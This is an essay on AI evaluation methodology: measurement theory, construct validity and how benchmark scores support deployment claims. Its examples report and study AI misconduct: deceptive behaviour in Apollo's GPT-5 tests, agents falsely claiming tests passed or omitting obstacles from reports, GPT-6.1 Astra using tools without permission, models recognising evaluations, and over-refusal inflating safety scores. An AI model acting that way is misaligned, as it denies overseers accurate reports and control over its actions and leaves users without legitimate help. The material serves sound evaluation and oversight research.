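# Directly observable versus composite properties as targets for AI evaluation

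## What makes a property observable or composite

An AI evaluation scores what a system writes or does. Some properties are directly observable in the output, such as whether a chatbot refused a request, how many words it wrote, or whether its code passed a test. Composite properties, such as helpfulness, honesty and fairness, have several parts, and people disagree about what those parts are.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit because of a scuffed wall. The chatbot replies in 140 words that landlords generally cannot charge for ordinary wear, adds that the rules differ from place to place, names a government housing website, and declines to predict whether she would win in court. One evaluator records the word count, the one named source, and no refusal, or perhaps a partial one. A second evaluator has the harder task of rating the same reply for helpfulness,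 honesty and fairness. To rate helpfulness, she must decide whether clarity counts as much as correctness, and she would like to know whether the tenant got her money back. Honesty depends partly on whether the caution about the court reflects anything like real uncertainty inside the system, which she cannot tell from the reply. To rate fairness, she would also need the replies that other tenants, with other names or dialects, received to the same question.

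### The vocabulary

An *observable property* is a feature of a system's output or actions that a person or program can score from the record with little interpretation, such as word count or whether a software test failed. A *composite property* has several parts that someone must define and weigh before scoring it. Helpfulness is composite on most accounts, because a reply can be correct but unclear, or clear but irrelevant.

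A *construct* is an abstract property that nobody can measure directly, so evaluators infer it from things they can observe. The term comes from psychology. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to the capabilities of language models, and contrasts them with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. An *indicator* is an observable property that evaluators score as evidence of a construct or as one part of a composite property. If a model answers algebra questions, its mathematical ability is the construct and its correct answers are indicators. A *proxy* is an indicator that an evaluator scores in place of the property she cares about. For example, the number of named sources in an answer is an indicator if she counts it as one of six signs of honesty, but it becomes a proxy if she reports it as the honesty score.

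Two more terms describe the quality of a score. *Reliability* is how consistent a score is across repeated scorings or different judges. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that reversing the order of questions in a personality questionnaire written for humans can substantially change a language model's answers, while a person's answers would stay stable. *Construct validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it names. A test of numerical reasoning lacks it if the scores mostly reflect language skill. Reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, two programs will agree on the word count of every reply, but word count is a poor measure of helpfulness.

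### Parts and visibility

It is easy to treat "composite" and "hidden" as one idea, because the best-known targets are both. They come apart in both directions.

Take a company that gives its chatbot ten formatting instructions and scores each reply by how many it followed. Let $x_j$ equal 1 if the reply followed instruction $j$ and 0 if it did not. The score is

$$I = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{10}$$

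This is an index. It is composite because somebody chose the ten instructions and weighted them equally, but every part of it can be observed in the reply. Social scientists often use such indexes. *Social connection and cognitive health*, a 2026 review, describes the Social Integration Index as a score whose items make up "social integration" by an exact linear formula, with equal weights and no measurement error, and warns that these assumptions often fail in practice.

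Whether a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia is a single fact, but an evaluator cannot observe it directly because the record contains only what the model wrote. The model may have written "Sydney" because it has the fact wrong, because the user asked it to play an ignorant character, or because its training rewarded agreement with users. The evaluator has to infer the belief from several answers given under different conditions.

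The mathematics of inferring something hidden differs from that of an index. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start with the easy case of a person's height, writing each measurement as $\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$, the true height plus an error. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the average of many measurements converges on $h$. For a hidden property $\xi$ with several indicators, the usual model is

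$$x_j = \lambda_j \xi + \epsilon_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the strength with which the property influences indicator $j$. Here the property produces the indicators, whereas in an index the indicators make up the property. So an evaluator who drops one of the ten formatting instructions has changed what $I$ measures. One who drops a single good indicator of a hidden ability has a noisier estimate of the same ability. Indicators of one hidden property should also correlate with each other, and nobody need expect that of formatting instructions.

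Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask evaluators to state whether a concept causes or "is defined by observable phenomena". Their example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first picks the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. She then lists the linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, counts each pattern in a system's output, and adds up the counts. The result is a composite whose parts are all stated explicitly, although people need guidelines and training to spot the patterns.

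Whether a property is observable or composite depends on how an evaluator defines it, not on its name. One evaluator may define helpfulness as the sum of correctness, clarity and completeness, while another treats it as a disposition of the system that all three reflect. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, a review from September 2026, reports broad agreement that a construct's label does not determine its measurement model, but continuing disagreement about what a composite is and how to interpret measurement error. The classifications below follow common usage, and different definitions would change several of them.

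| Target | Parts | Visible in the record? | What the evaluator must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | One | Yes | How to count code and hyphens |
| Code passes a given test | One | Yes | Almost nothing, once the test exists |
| Refusal | One | Yes, with some interpretation | Whether a partial refusal counts |
| Evasiveness | One or several | Partly | What a direct answer would have been |
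| Formatting instructions followed, out of ten | Several | Yes | Which ten, and their weights |
| Demeaning text | Several | Yes, to trained annotators | Which groups and which patterns |
| Belief about one fact | One | No | When a statement reflects a belief |
| Honesty | Several | Partly | How stated and actual belief compare |
| Helpfulness | Several | Partly | Whose needs count, and which effects |
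| Fairness | Several | Partly, across many replies | Which conception of fairness applies |

### Degrees of interpretation

The middle column of the table has more than two values because "observable" is a matter of degree. Even measuring height requires some decisions. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether hair and shoes should count, and point out that sitting height may be the relevant figure for someone who uses a wheelchair. The right choice depends on what the measurement is for.

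Counting the words in the reply about the deposit requires only a convention about hyphens, but deciding whether the reply is a refusal requires a rule, because the chatbot answered one question and declined another. The reply counts as a refusal under a rule that includes declining any part of the request, but not under one that requires giving no substantive answer. Both rules are defensible, so a refusal rate means little unless the evaluator publishes the rule she used.

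A judge needs more than a rule to decide whether the reply is evasive. The judge has to know what a direct answer would have looked like and whether the law allows one. Declining to predict the outcome was accurate if it depends on the local court, but evasive if a statute settles the matter. The reply reads the same in both cases, so the judge has to bring in facts from outside the record, and some judges will also want to consider a motive.

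People can disagree even when the label is a simple yes or no. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023) had two people decide from titles and abstracts whether each of 64 papers belonged in their review. The two had completed a training round and used a flowchart, but they still disagreed on 13 papers. The team resolved the disagreements easily and amended the flowchart. Sorting abstracts is a different task from sorting chatbot replies, but both require a reader to apply a written rule to a text.

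A workable test for "little interpretation" is whether a stranger, given only the record and the written rule, would give the same score. Word count passes this test, and so does refusal if the rule is good, but evasiveness mostly fails it.

### Where the distinction comes from

The dispute over whether a concept is anything more than its measurement is about a century old. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, created pressures so high that all known gauges broke down, leaving him unsure how to state the pressure he had reached. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view that became known as operationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman applied it even to length. Measuring with a ruler and timing the travel of light are different operations, so strictly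 they give two concepts, which may share a name where their results agree. By that standard, a script that searches replies for "I can't help with that" and a language model that judges whether a reply refuses measure two different things, both called "refusal rate", until someone shows that their results agree.

Operationalism greatly influenced debates about method in psychology, though philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard it as extreme and outmoded. Part of the difficulty was that psychologists wanted to talk about traits such as anxiety without reducing them to one procedure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how they could. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. A tester who reports only the correlation offers no interpretation to dispute.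 If she claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead, and she then needs further evidence, such as how the scores relate to friends' ratings of tenseness.

Cronbach and Meehl accepted that some tests need no construct, because when a test is a sample of the work itself, the behaviour may be what the tester cares about. But they disagreed with the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who had called any claim beyond a test's specific criterion "pure speculation". Temperature was one of their counterexamples. People began with a vague sense of hot and cold, found that the expansion of mercury tracked it and gave steadier readings, and came to trust the thermometer more than their sense of touch. A property that is first judged by impression can become close to observable once the instruments and the theory are good enough.

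Clinical psychology has long used both kinds of measure. A therapist may count a patient's panic attacks, or use a questionnaire to estimate how anxious the patient generally is. *Validity Issues in Clinical Assessment* (Foster and Cone, 1995) argues that the evidence a measure needs depends on its purpose and on whether it is meant to assess a behaviour or a construct. In both cases, it says, investigators must first establish that the scores reflect what the measure claims to assess, and only then ask what the scores mean and what use they have. A tool that counts an AI model's refusals but misses the polite ones would fail at the first step.

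Jacobs and Wallach applied this theory to algorithmic fairness. They argued that many of the harms discussed in that literature arise when a system's designers confuse a construct with what they measured. In one of their cases, American healthcare models chose patients for extra care by predicted cost, a proxy for medical need. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs because their access to care differed. In one model, Black patients made up only 18% of those selected.

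### Two places to start

Some evaluators start with a behaviour, write a rule for scoring it, and count how often it occurs. They might report that a system refused 12 of 200 requests of a given kind. Others can repeat the count and dispute individual cases without a theory of what goes on inside the model. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) lend support to this approach in *Measurement to Meaning*, where they observe that a claim close to the measurement needs less evidence than an ambitious one. The approach is often clearly right for a system with a fixed job. Wang and colleagues favour a different approach for general-purpose systems, but they accept that it is sensible to evaluate a driving algorithm by testing it on driving.

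Evaluators presumably count refusals because refusals bear on safety or helpfulness, and readers will treat the count as a measure of those properties even if the evaluator tells them not to. Readers can also infer little from the count about kinds of request that the evaluation left out.

Other evaluators begin with the property people care about and work down to behaviours. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) notes that "reasoning", "fairness" and "creativity" each have several reasonable definitions, and recommends defining the concept explicitly before building a benchmark or writing instructions for a judge. Wallach and colleagues add that a written definition lets policymakers, users and members of affected groups debate what the property should include without having to decipher a scoring script. Wang and colleagues want to use constructs to predict performance.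 Nobody can test a general-purpose system on every task it will meet, but a well-measured underlying ability might indicate how it will do on new ones. They cite an analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks in which three constructs (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained a high proportion of the variation in performance.

That analysis is about cognitive tasks, so it doesn't show that honesty or helpfulness has an equally simple structure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire written specifically for language models. The models' descriptions of themselves fell into a coherent set of factors, but those factors were largely disconnected from what human observers of the same models saw. This is strong evidence against trusting a construct because its statistics are tidy. It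 is much weaker evidence against starting from properties, because the study found the gap by comparing the questionnaire with an outside measure, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

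## Deciding what the result must support

Whether to start from a behaviour or from a property depends on what someone will do with the result. An evaluator should write down the claim or decision before she chooses what to score, and make it specific enough to be wrong. Instead of "We evaluated the model for honesty", which only gives a topic, she could write "This model's reports on its coding work are accurate enough that we can stop checking them by hand." That claim specifies a system, a task and a decision, so a critic can say what evidence would count against it.

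### From a score to a claim

Salaudeen and colleagues built a framework for this step. They separate a measurement (a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad) from an evaluation, which interprets it (the system is good at competition algebra), and from a claim that somebody then makes (the system reasons about mathematics as well as a person). The same measurement can support one claim and fail to support another. They compare the claim that the system can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook with the claim that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. To find out what evidence a claim needs, they ask three questions:

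1. Is the claim about something that people can measure directly, which they call a criterion, or about a construct? Accuracy on the textbook exercises is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct.
2. Is the claim about the property the evaluator measured, or about a different one?
3. If it is about a different one, does the score support the claim directly, or only by way of a construct in between?

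If the claim is only about olympiad problems, the evaluator has already measured the right thing, but she still has to show that her problems cover the relevant range and that the result holds in the settings the claim mentions. If the claim is about the textbook, she also needs evidence that olympiad scores predict textbook scores, which she could get by, for instance, running several systems on both. Salaudeen and colleagues consider this a reasonable inference because the techniques overlap. But the olympiad is a contest for school students and its problems do not require university linear algebra, so even this inference is worth checking.

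When nobody can collect the textbook scores, the evaluator has to argue that olympiad problems measure mathematical reasoning, and that mathematical reasoning produces correct answers to textbook exercises. Either claim can be false. A claim about mathematical reasoning itself needs evidence that olympiad scores agree with other measures of reasoning and do not mainly reflect memory or verbal fluency.

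The framework's main conclusion is that an evaluator needs more evidence the further her claim goes beyond what she measured. This conclusion is supported by argument and examples, not by an experiment. The main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts with web access answered 34% correctly. That difference is good evidence that the questions test specialised knowledge, so a high score supports a claim about answering questions of this kind. A high score is weaker support for a claim about graduate-level science in general, because the set omits medicine, engineering and open-ended questions, and the paper that introduced GPQA did not show that scores predict results in real graduate exams. A claim about general reasoning would also need evidence that separates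 reasoning from memorised facts, which that paper did not provide.

A weak measure of reasoning can still be a good measure of something narrower. This matters because the people who make claims from a benchmark are often not the people who run it, and nobody can build a new test for every claim. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore allow an evaluator to start with an existing score and work out which claims it supports. She risks stretching the claim to fit the score, but writing the claim down beforehand makes any stretching visible.

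Good predictions can sometimes replace a theory. Under the framework, which draws on the educational researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, people could use olympiad scores to predict linear algebra scores if the predictions were reliable, even if they disagreed about what the olympiad measures. This helps much less with safety claims, because the outcomes that matter may be rare or appear only after release.

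The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues disagree that validity depends on the claim. They hold that a test is valid if differences in the property cause differences in the scores, and that how people use the scores is a separate matter. Salaudeen and colleagues reject this view for AI because people use the scores to make high-stakes decisions. Under either view, an evaluator still needs a sound measure and a reason to think it suits the decision.

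### "Honest enough to deploy"

Suppose a company gives a coding agent 500 tasks and compares the agent's final report on each task with the log of what it did. In 15 cases, or 3%, the agent reported that a test had passed without having run it. A manager wants to conclude that the model is honest enough to deploy.

The company measured the rate of false reports in coding tasks, whereas honesty is a construct. The manager could use that rate directly to predict how often customers will see false reports. If the company had audited customers' work with earlier releases, comparing those audits with its test results would help support the prediction. Or he could argue that a low rate of false reports indicates an honest model, which will also be truthful about its confidence, its sources and its mistakes. For that he needs evidence that false reports in coding correlate with dishonesty elsewhere.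 Without it, he should limit the claim to reports on coding work.

Deciding whether a result is good enough requires a threshold, which cannot come from the measurement itself. A false-report rate of 3% might be tolerable where a programmer reads every change but unacceptable where the agent files tax returns unattended. Salaudeen and colleagues also accept that the same claim and evidence can justify going ahead in one context and stopping in another. They recommend that the people responsible decide in advance how much risk they will tolerate, demand stronger evidence where the potential harm is greater, and publish their reasons with the decision.

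### What a behaviour rate leaves out

The 3% is also an average over the 500 tasks the company happened to choose. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that such averages do not measure what people want to know, which is what a system would do in situations it may not have met. The paper treats capabilities and propensities as *dispositions*, stable features of a system that appear only under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even on a shelf, because it would break if hit hard enough. Measuring its fragility requires finding out how much force breaks it.

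They write the quantity an evaluator should estimate as

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

which is the probability of a behaviour $v$, given the features of the situation $\pi$ and the properties of the system $\theta$. The evaluator keeps the system fixed and varies the situation. For a capability, she varies what makes the task harder, such as the number of steps in an arithmetic problem. For a propensity, she varies what gives the system a reason to act, such as an urgent request or a sign that nobody is monitoring. The result is a curve, from which she can read, for example, the number of steps at which the system starts to fail.

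Voudouris and colleagues compare reporting a benchmark score of 62.5% to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a thermometer. Someone dips eight improvised indicators into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five react, so the person reports the temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would produce a higher figure, but a different set of indicators could too, and the figure can't be used to estimate temperatures outside the range the indicators cover.

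Their alternative has four steps. The evaluator first specifies which system she is measuring, since a model behaves differently with safety filters than without them. She then proposes which features of the situation affect the behaviour, puts those features on a scale before running any tests, and records how the behaviour changes as she varies them.

Results for an older model show how much the conditions can matter. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 3% of runs when it had a weakly worded goal and in 21% when the goal was strong. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix. If a share $w$ of the runs has a strong goal, it is

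$$r = 0.21w + 0.03(1 - w)$$

The rate is 4.8% if a tenth of the runs use strong goals and 12% if half of them do, and both figures would be correct for the same model. The choice of system also mattered, as a "helpful-only" variant of GPT-5 was almost always deceptive, even with the weak goal.

The same tests also raise a difficulty for the dispositional account. OpenAI's o3 was almost always honest in this evaluation, but it was more deceptive in others and had a higher average deception rate than the other model. Voudouris and colleagues maintain that dispositions allow systems to be compared, but it is unclear from these results which of the two models is more deceptive. They could reply that comparisons hold only under matched conditions, or that deception covers several dispositions. Either reply is reasonable, but someone deciding whether to release a model must still choose which conditions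 matter most.

Voudouris and colleagues also acknowledge that no mature theory specifies which features of a situation matter for AI systems, so an evaluator with a release next month cannot carry out their programme in full. Their own example shows that varying the conditions carefully does not help if the behaviour being scored is the wrong one for the claim. They set out to measure a propensity for honest answers under pressure, but they propose to score whether the system gives disallowed procedural advice. A system could refuse such a request and lie about its reason, or comply and be completely honest. The argument is convincing as a demand that evaluators state their conditions, but it does not show that every simple rate is useless, and its proponents accept that such rates serve "narrow engineering purposes".

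### Decisions that need only a behaviour

Regression testing is one of those purposes. Developers rerun the same cases after each change to see whether anything has become worse. If the previous version refused 187 of 200 prohibited requests and the new one refuses 151 under the same settings, they have a reason to investigate. For that purpose, the 200 requests don't need to represent everything users ask.

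Showing that a system has broken a ban on a specific act takes even less evidence. If an agent must never delete a customer's backups, one deletion in the log is enough. Showing that the agent will keep to the ban is much harder. If it deletes backups with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no deletion in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So 300 clean runs are good evidence that the rate is below roughly 1%, but only under conditions like those of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, similarly warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

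An average can be the right basis for a decision if it comes from the right conditions. OpenAI used the distribution of real conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of the outputs of a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million outputs. The estimate covers the model's own safety training without the other safeguards around it. It assumes that people will use the newer model much as they used the older one, and it supports no conclusion about a determined attacker. It may well be enough for deciding whether ordinary use requires another filter.

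### Decisions that need a composite property

Procurement usually needs more than results on directly observable properties. A housing authority that buys a chatbot for tenants wants them to get useful help, so it has to decide what helpfulness includes before it can compare products. It can still write observable requirements into the contract.

Regulators face a similar problem, because they want to prevent a broad harm but need a legal trigger that both they and developers can check. Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers have more obligations if their models are classified as posing that risk. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the classification may become meaningless if the benchmarks do not capture the risk. Many benchmarks may have this weakness, since a review of 445 benchmarks cited by Voudouris and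 colleagues found that nearly half target phenomena that are undefined or whose definitions are contested.

A developer deciding on a release has to weigh several properties at once. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose its actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used external tools or services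 without permission, even when that could be unsafe. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions poor results on instruction-following tests.

Some of these behaviours are close to observable. An outsider with the log and a list of permissions could check whether the agent used a tool that its user had not allowed, or whether its report matched its actions. Calling a false report deceptive takes more interpretation, because the agent may have made a mistake. None of the four articles explains how OpenAI distinguished deception from error, and none gives a failure rate, a threshold or test conditions. Three of them rely on the Wall Street Journal, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

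The system card for GPT-6 Astra suggests what OpenAI may have measured. It lists "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" as tests of deceptive interactions with users, and puts tests of whether the model respects warnings and automatic review under "Obeying Restrictions". OpenAI may have run the same tests on GPT-6.1, but the articles do not confirm this. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* also cites British government results on out-of-scope attacks, but those came from simulations that used GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

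The decision also involved a trade-off. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Knowing the rate of unauthorised actions is not enough to decide how much unfinished work is worth accepting to reduce it.

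OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, although it too had become worse in one respect related to honesty. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The finding about omitted obstacles presumably comes from the "Blocker Deception" evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes it riskier to infer its behaviour in use from tests. OpenAI may have released it because the decline was smaller than in GPT-6.1, or because the improvement in scope mattered more. Outsiders cannot tell without comparable rates and thresholds for the two versions.

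The public can draw only a fairly narrow conclusion about GPT-6.1, that OpenAI judged the model to fall short of the company's standard in internal tests of scope and of reporting. That judgment was enough to withhold the model, because one serious shortfall can justify stopping a release. Approving a release requires a much broader claim, that no shortfall that serious remains under the conditions in which people will use the model.

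### Five claims and their targets

The same asymmetry affects how useful a narrower claim is. If housing advisers find legal errors in four of 100 chatbot answers, the authority may have enough reason to reject the product. If they find none, the authority still doesn't know whether tenants will understand the answers or can act on them. An evaluator who narrows a claim should therefore check that the decision-maker can still use it. The figures in the table are invented.

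| Claim | Target it needs | Evidence beyond the score | Narrower claim to fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The update refuses prohibited requests as reliably as the last version." | Observable: refusals on a fixed set of requests | Identical settings and a published rule for partial refusals | "It refused 188 of these 200 requests, and the last version refused 187." |
| "The agent will not delete customers' backups." | Observable: deletions in the action log | Enough runs, including some where deletion would make the task easier | "It deleted no backups in 300 runs of these tasks." |
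| "The chatbot will help our tenants." | Composite: helpfulness to those tenants | An agreed list of parts, and evidence that scores predict how tenants fare | "Housing advisers found legal errors in 4 of 100 answers." |
| "This model is honest enough to deploy." | Construct: honesty under the conditions of use | Evidence linking different kinds of dishonesty, and a threshold set in advance | "In 500 coding tasks, 3% of its reports contradicted the log." |
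| "This model poses a systemic risk." | Composite: the likelihood and scale of several harms | Evidence that benchmark scores track those harms | "It scored above the regulator's threshold on this benchmark." |

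## Splitting a composite property and combining the scores

To compare chatbots for helpfulness, the housing authority's evaluator has to decide how to split helpfulness into parts, what to score for each part, and how to combine the scores. Any of these decisions can change which chatbot the authority buys.

### From a loose concept to a score

Wallach and colleagues recommend a route that two political scientists, Robert Adcock and David Collier, set out for their own field in 2001. It has four levels, which the authority's evaluator might fill in as follows:

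1. The *background concept* is everything that people mean by the word. Tenants may mean a quick answer, housing advisers an accurate one, and the authority fewer phone calls.
2. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, with an indicator for each part and a rule for combining them. The evaluator might define a helpful reply as one that is legally correct, that a tenant can understand, and that covers every step she has to take.
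3. The *measurement instruments* are the procedures that produce scores, such as a guide for the advisers who check the law, a comprehension quiz for tenants, and a script that adds up the results.
4. The *measurements* are the scores themselves.

Wallach and colleagues call writing an explicit definition *systematization* and developing instruments from that definition *operationalization*. Separating the two steps makes it clear whether an objection is to the definition, as when a tenants' group wants politeness on the list, or to an instrument, as when a statistician finds the quiz too easy. In practice the evaluator will go back and forth between the steps, because she may define a part and then find that she lacks the resources to score it.

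*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), which uses the same four levels, also asks evaluators to name the instances they are measuring and the population those instances come from. Here the instances are replies, and the population is replies to the questions tenants actually send, which may differ a lot from the questions staff invent for a test. The paper describes validity problems as slippage between the levels. If the definition requires that tenants understand the reply, but the guide asks annotators whether it is well written, a polished reply will score high even if tenants can't understand it. Slippage can also come from a bug, such as a script that leaves one indicator out of the sum.

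### Skipping the definition

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often seem to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a general definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers to apply it. Each worker has to decide whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype, so two careful workers can disagree about the same sentence without either making a mistake. Hiring more workers would make the average more stable, but it would still combine judgements about two different concepts.

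Whoever writes the scoring script usually makes the missing decisions. For example, an evaluator measuring how often a model regurgitates its training data has to choose the minimum length of a copied passage. Wallach and colleagues ask whether it should be 30 tokens (word fragments) or 50. A model that often copies 40-token passages would have a high regurgitation rate with the 30-token minimum but a low one with the 50-token minimum. A copyright lawyer who sees only the final rate can't tell which minimum the evaluator used.

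Without a definition, it is also hard to say what counts as a flaw. Scores on some mathematics benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a system's training data. This is a serious problem if "mathematical reasoning" means working out unfamiliar problems, but much less serious if it means getting common sums right. The benchmarks are based on different ideas of the skill, ranging from solving problems (MATH) to contributing to research (FrontierMath), and their definitions are mostly incomplete.

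A loosely defined concept is less of a problem when the evaluator only wants a ranking. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue against treating benchmark scores as measurements of intelligence, but accept that benchmarks can reliably rank models with the same training data across related tasks. So a developer may not need a definition to compare two versions of a training method, but a buyer who wants a helpful product does need one.

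### Effects of a property and parts of a property

By dividing helpfulness into three parts, the evaluator also commits herself to a view of how the parts relate to the whole. Researchers call a model *reflective* if a hidden property produces the indicators, and *formative* if the indicators make up the property. Sühr and colleagues write the formative model as

$$\eta = \tau + \gamma_1 y_1 + \gamma_2 y_2 + \dots + \gamma_k y_k + \delta$$

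where $\eta$ is the property, each $y_i$ is a part, $\gamma_i$ is its weight and $\tau$ is a constant. The last term, $\delta$, stands for whatever else contributes to the property but is missing from the list. An evaluator who stipulates that her three parts are all there is to helpfulness can drop $\delta$, which leaves an ordinary index.

The standard example of a formative property is socioeconomic status, which researchers build from indicators such as income, education and occupation. A woman who loses her job falls in status but keeps her degree. Because formative indicators need not correlate, *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* advises against testing them for internal consistency, or how closely a scale's items agree with one another. Low consistency is a warning sign in a reflective scale but reveals very little about a formative one.

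Dropping a reflective indicator can add little noise if the indicators are equally good measures of one property. Suppose ten indicators each equal the hidden property plus an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. Their average has an error variance of $\sigma^2/10$. With nine indicators it is $\sigma^2/9$, so the typical error grows by about 5%, and the average still estimates the same property. But if the evaluator drops legal correctness from her definition of helpfulness, her score measures only how clear and thorough the replies are, and legally wrong replies can score well. Testing more replies would make the score more precise, but it would still leave out legal correctness.

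Correlations in the data can't show which model is right. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* points out that indicators can correlate because they share wording or a scoring method, and that models with different meanings can fit the same data equally well. It also describes a common mistake it calls construct drift, in which a researcher starts with a broad set of parts, deletes those that correlate weakly with the rest, and reports the remainder as a reliable scale under the original name.

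The same mistake can occur with AI safety scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated strongly with each other (0.89). Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. An evaluator who assumed that safety was a single underlying property might remove OR-Bench-Hard as a bad indicator. The resulting safety score would look more consistent, but a model could do well on it by refusing almost everything.

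### Four rules for two assistants

Suppose the authority has kept all three parts and tested two assistants. Each score is the share of replies that passed the check for that part. Assistant A scores 0.9 for clarity, 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for correctness, while Assistant B scores 0.75 for each. The evaluator can combine the scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ by taking their weighted average, $w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3$, their geometric mean, $(s_1 s_2 s_3)^{1/3}$, or the lowest score.

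| Rule | A | B | Ranked first | Value judgement in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.767 | 0.750 | A | A gain in clarity makes up for an equal loss of correctness |
| Weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.750 | B | Correctness matters twice as much as clarity or completeness |
| Geometric mean | 0.740 | 0.750 | B | A gain counts for more on a part that is weak |
| Lowest part | 0.500 | 0.750 | B | Nothing makes up for the worst part |

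Equal weights, like any others, determine how much a gain in one part offsets a loss in another, although they are often treated as neutral. If correctness has weight $w$ and the other two parts share the rest equally, A scores $0.9 - 0.4w$ and B always scores 0.75, so A ranks first only if $w$ is below 0.375. Equal weighting sets $w$ to 0.333, so giving correctness a little more weight would put B first.

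The geometric mean still lets strengths make up for weaknesses, but less than the arithmetic mean does. Raising A's correctness from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the product of its scores by 1.2, whereas raising its clarity from 0.9 to 1.0 multiplies it by only about 1.11. A score of zero on any part makes the overall score zero.

Under the lowest-part rule, a high score on one part cannot make up for a low score on another, which suits a product that is only as good as its weakest feature. The rule also ignores every score except the lowest, so A's developer would gain nothing by improving clarity. Chance also biases the result downward. If B's true rate is 0.75 on every part and the evaluator checks 100 separate replies for each, at least one part will usually score below 0.75, and B's lowest score will average about 0.71.

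A part's influence on the ranking can also differ from its stated weight. If ten competing products all score between 0.88 and 0.92 for clarity but range from 0.3 to 0.9 for correctness, correctness will largely decide the ranking even under equal weights. An evaluator can rescale the scores so that the parts vary equally. But then each product's total depends on which competitors are in the comparison, and adding a poor one can change the order of the others.

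### Composite scores in use

Published composites involve the same choices, sometimes made by accident. MMLU, for example, tests knowledge across many subjects with multiple-choice questions. Sühr and colleagues count 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average over questions gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry. There is no obvious reason to treat law as the better sign of general intelligence.

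The choice between pooling questions and averaging subject scores can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model answers 90% of the law questions and 60% of the chemistry questions correctly, and another answers 80% and 95%. Pooling the questions from these two subjects puts the first model ahead, 85.6% to 82.2%. Averaging the two subject scores puts the second model ahead, 87.5% to 75%.

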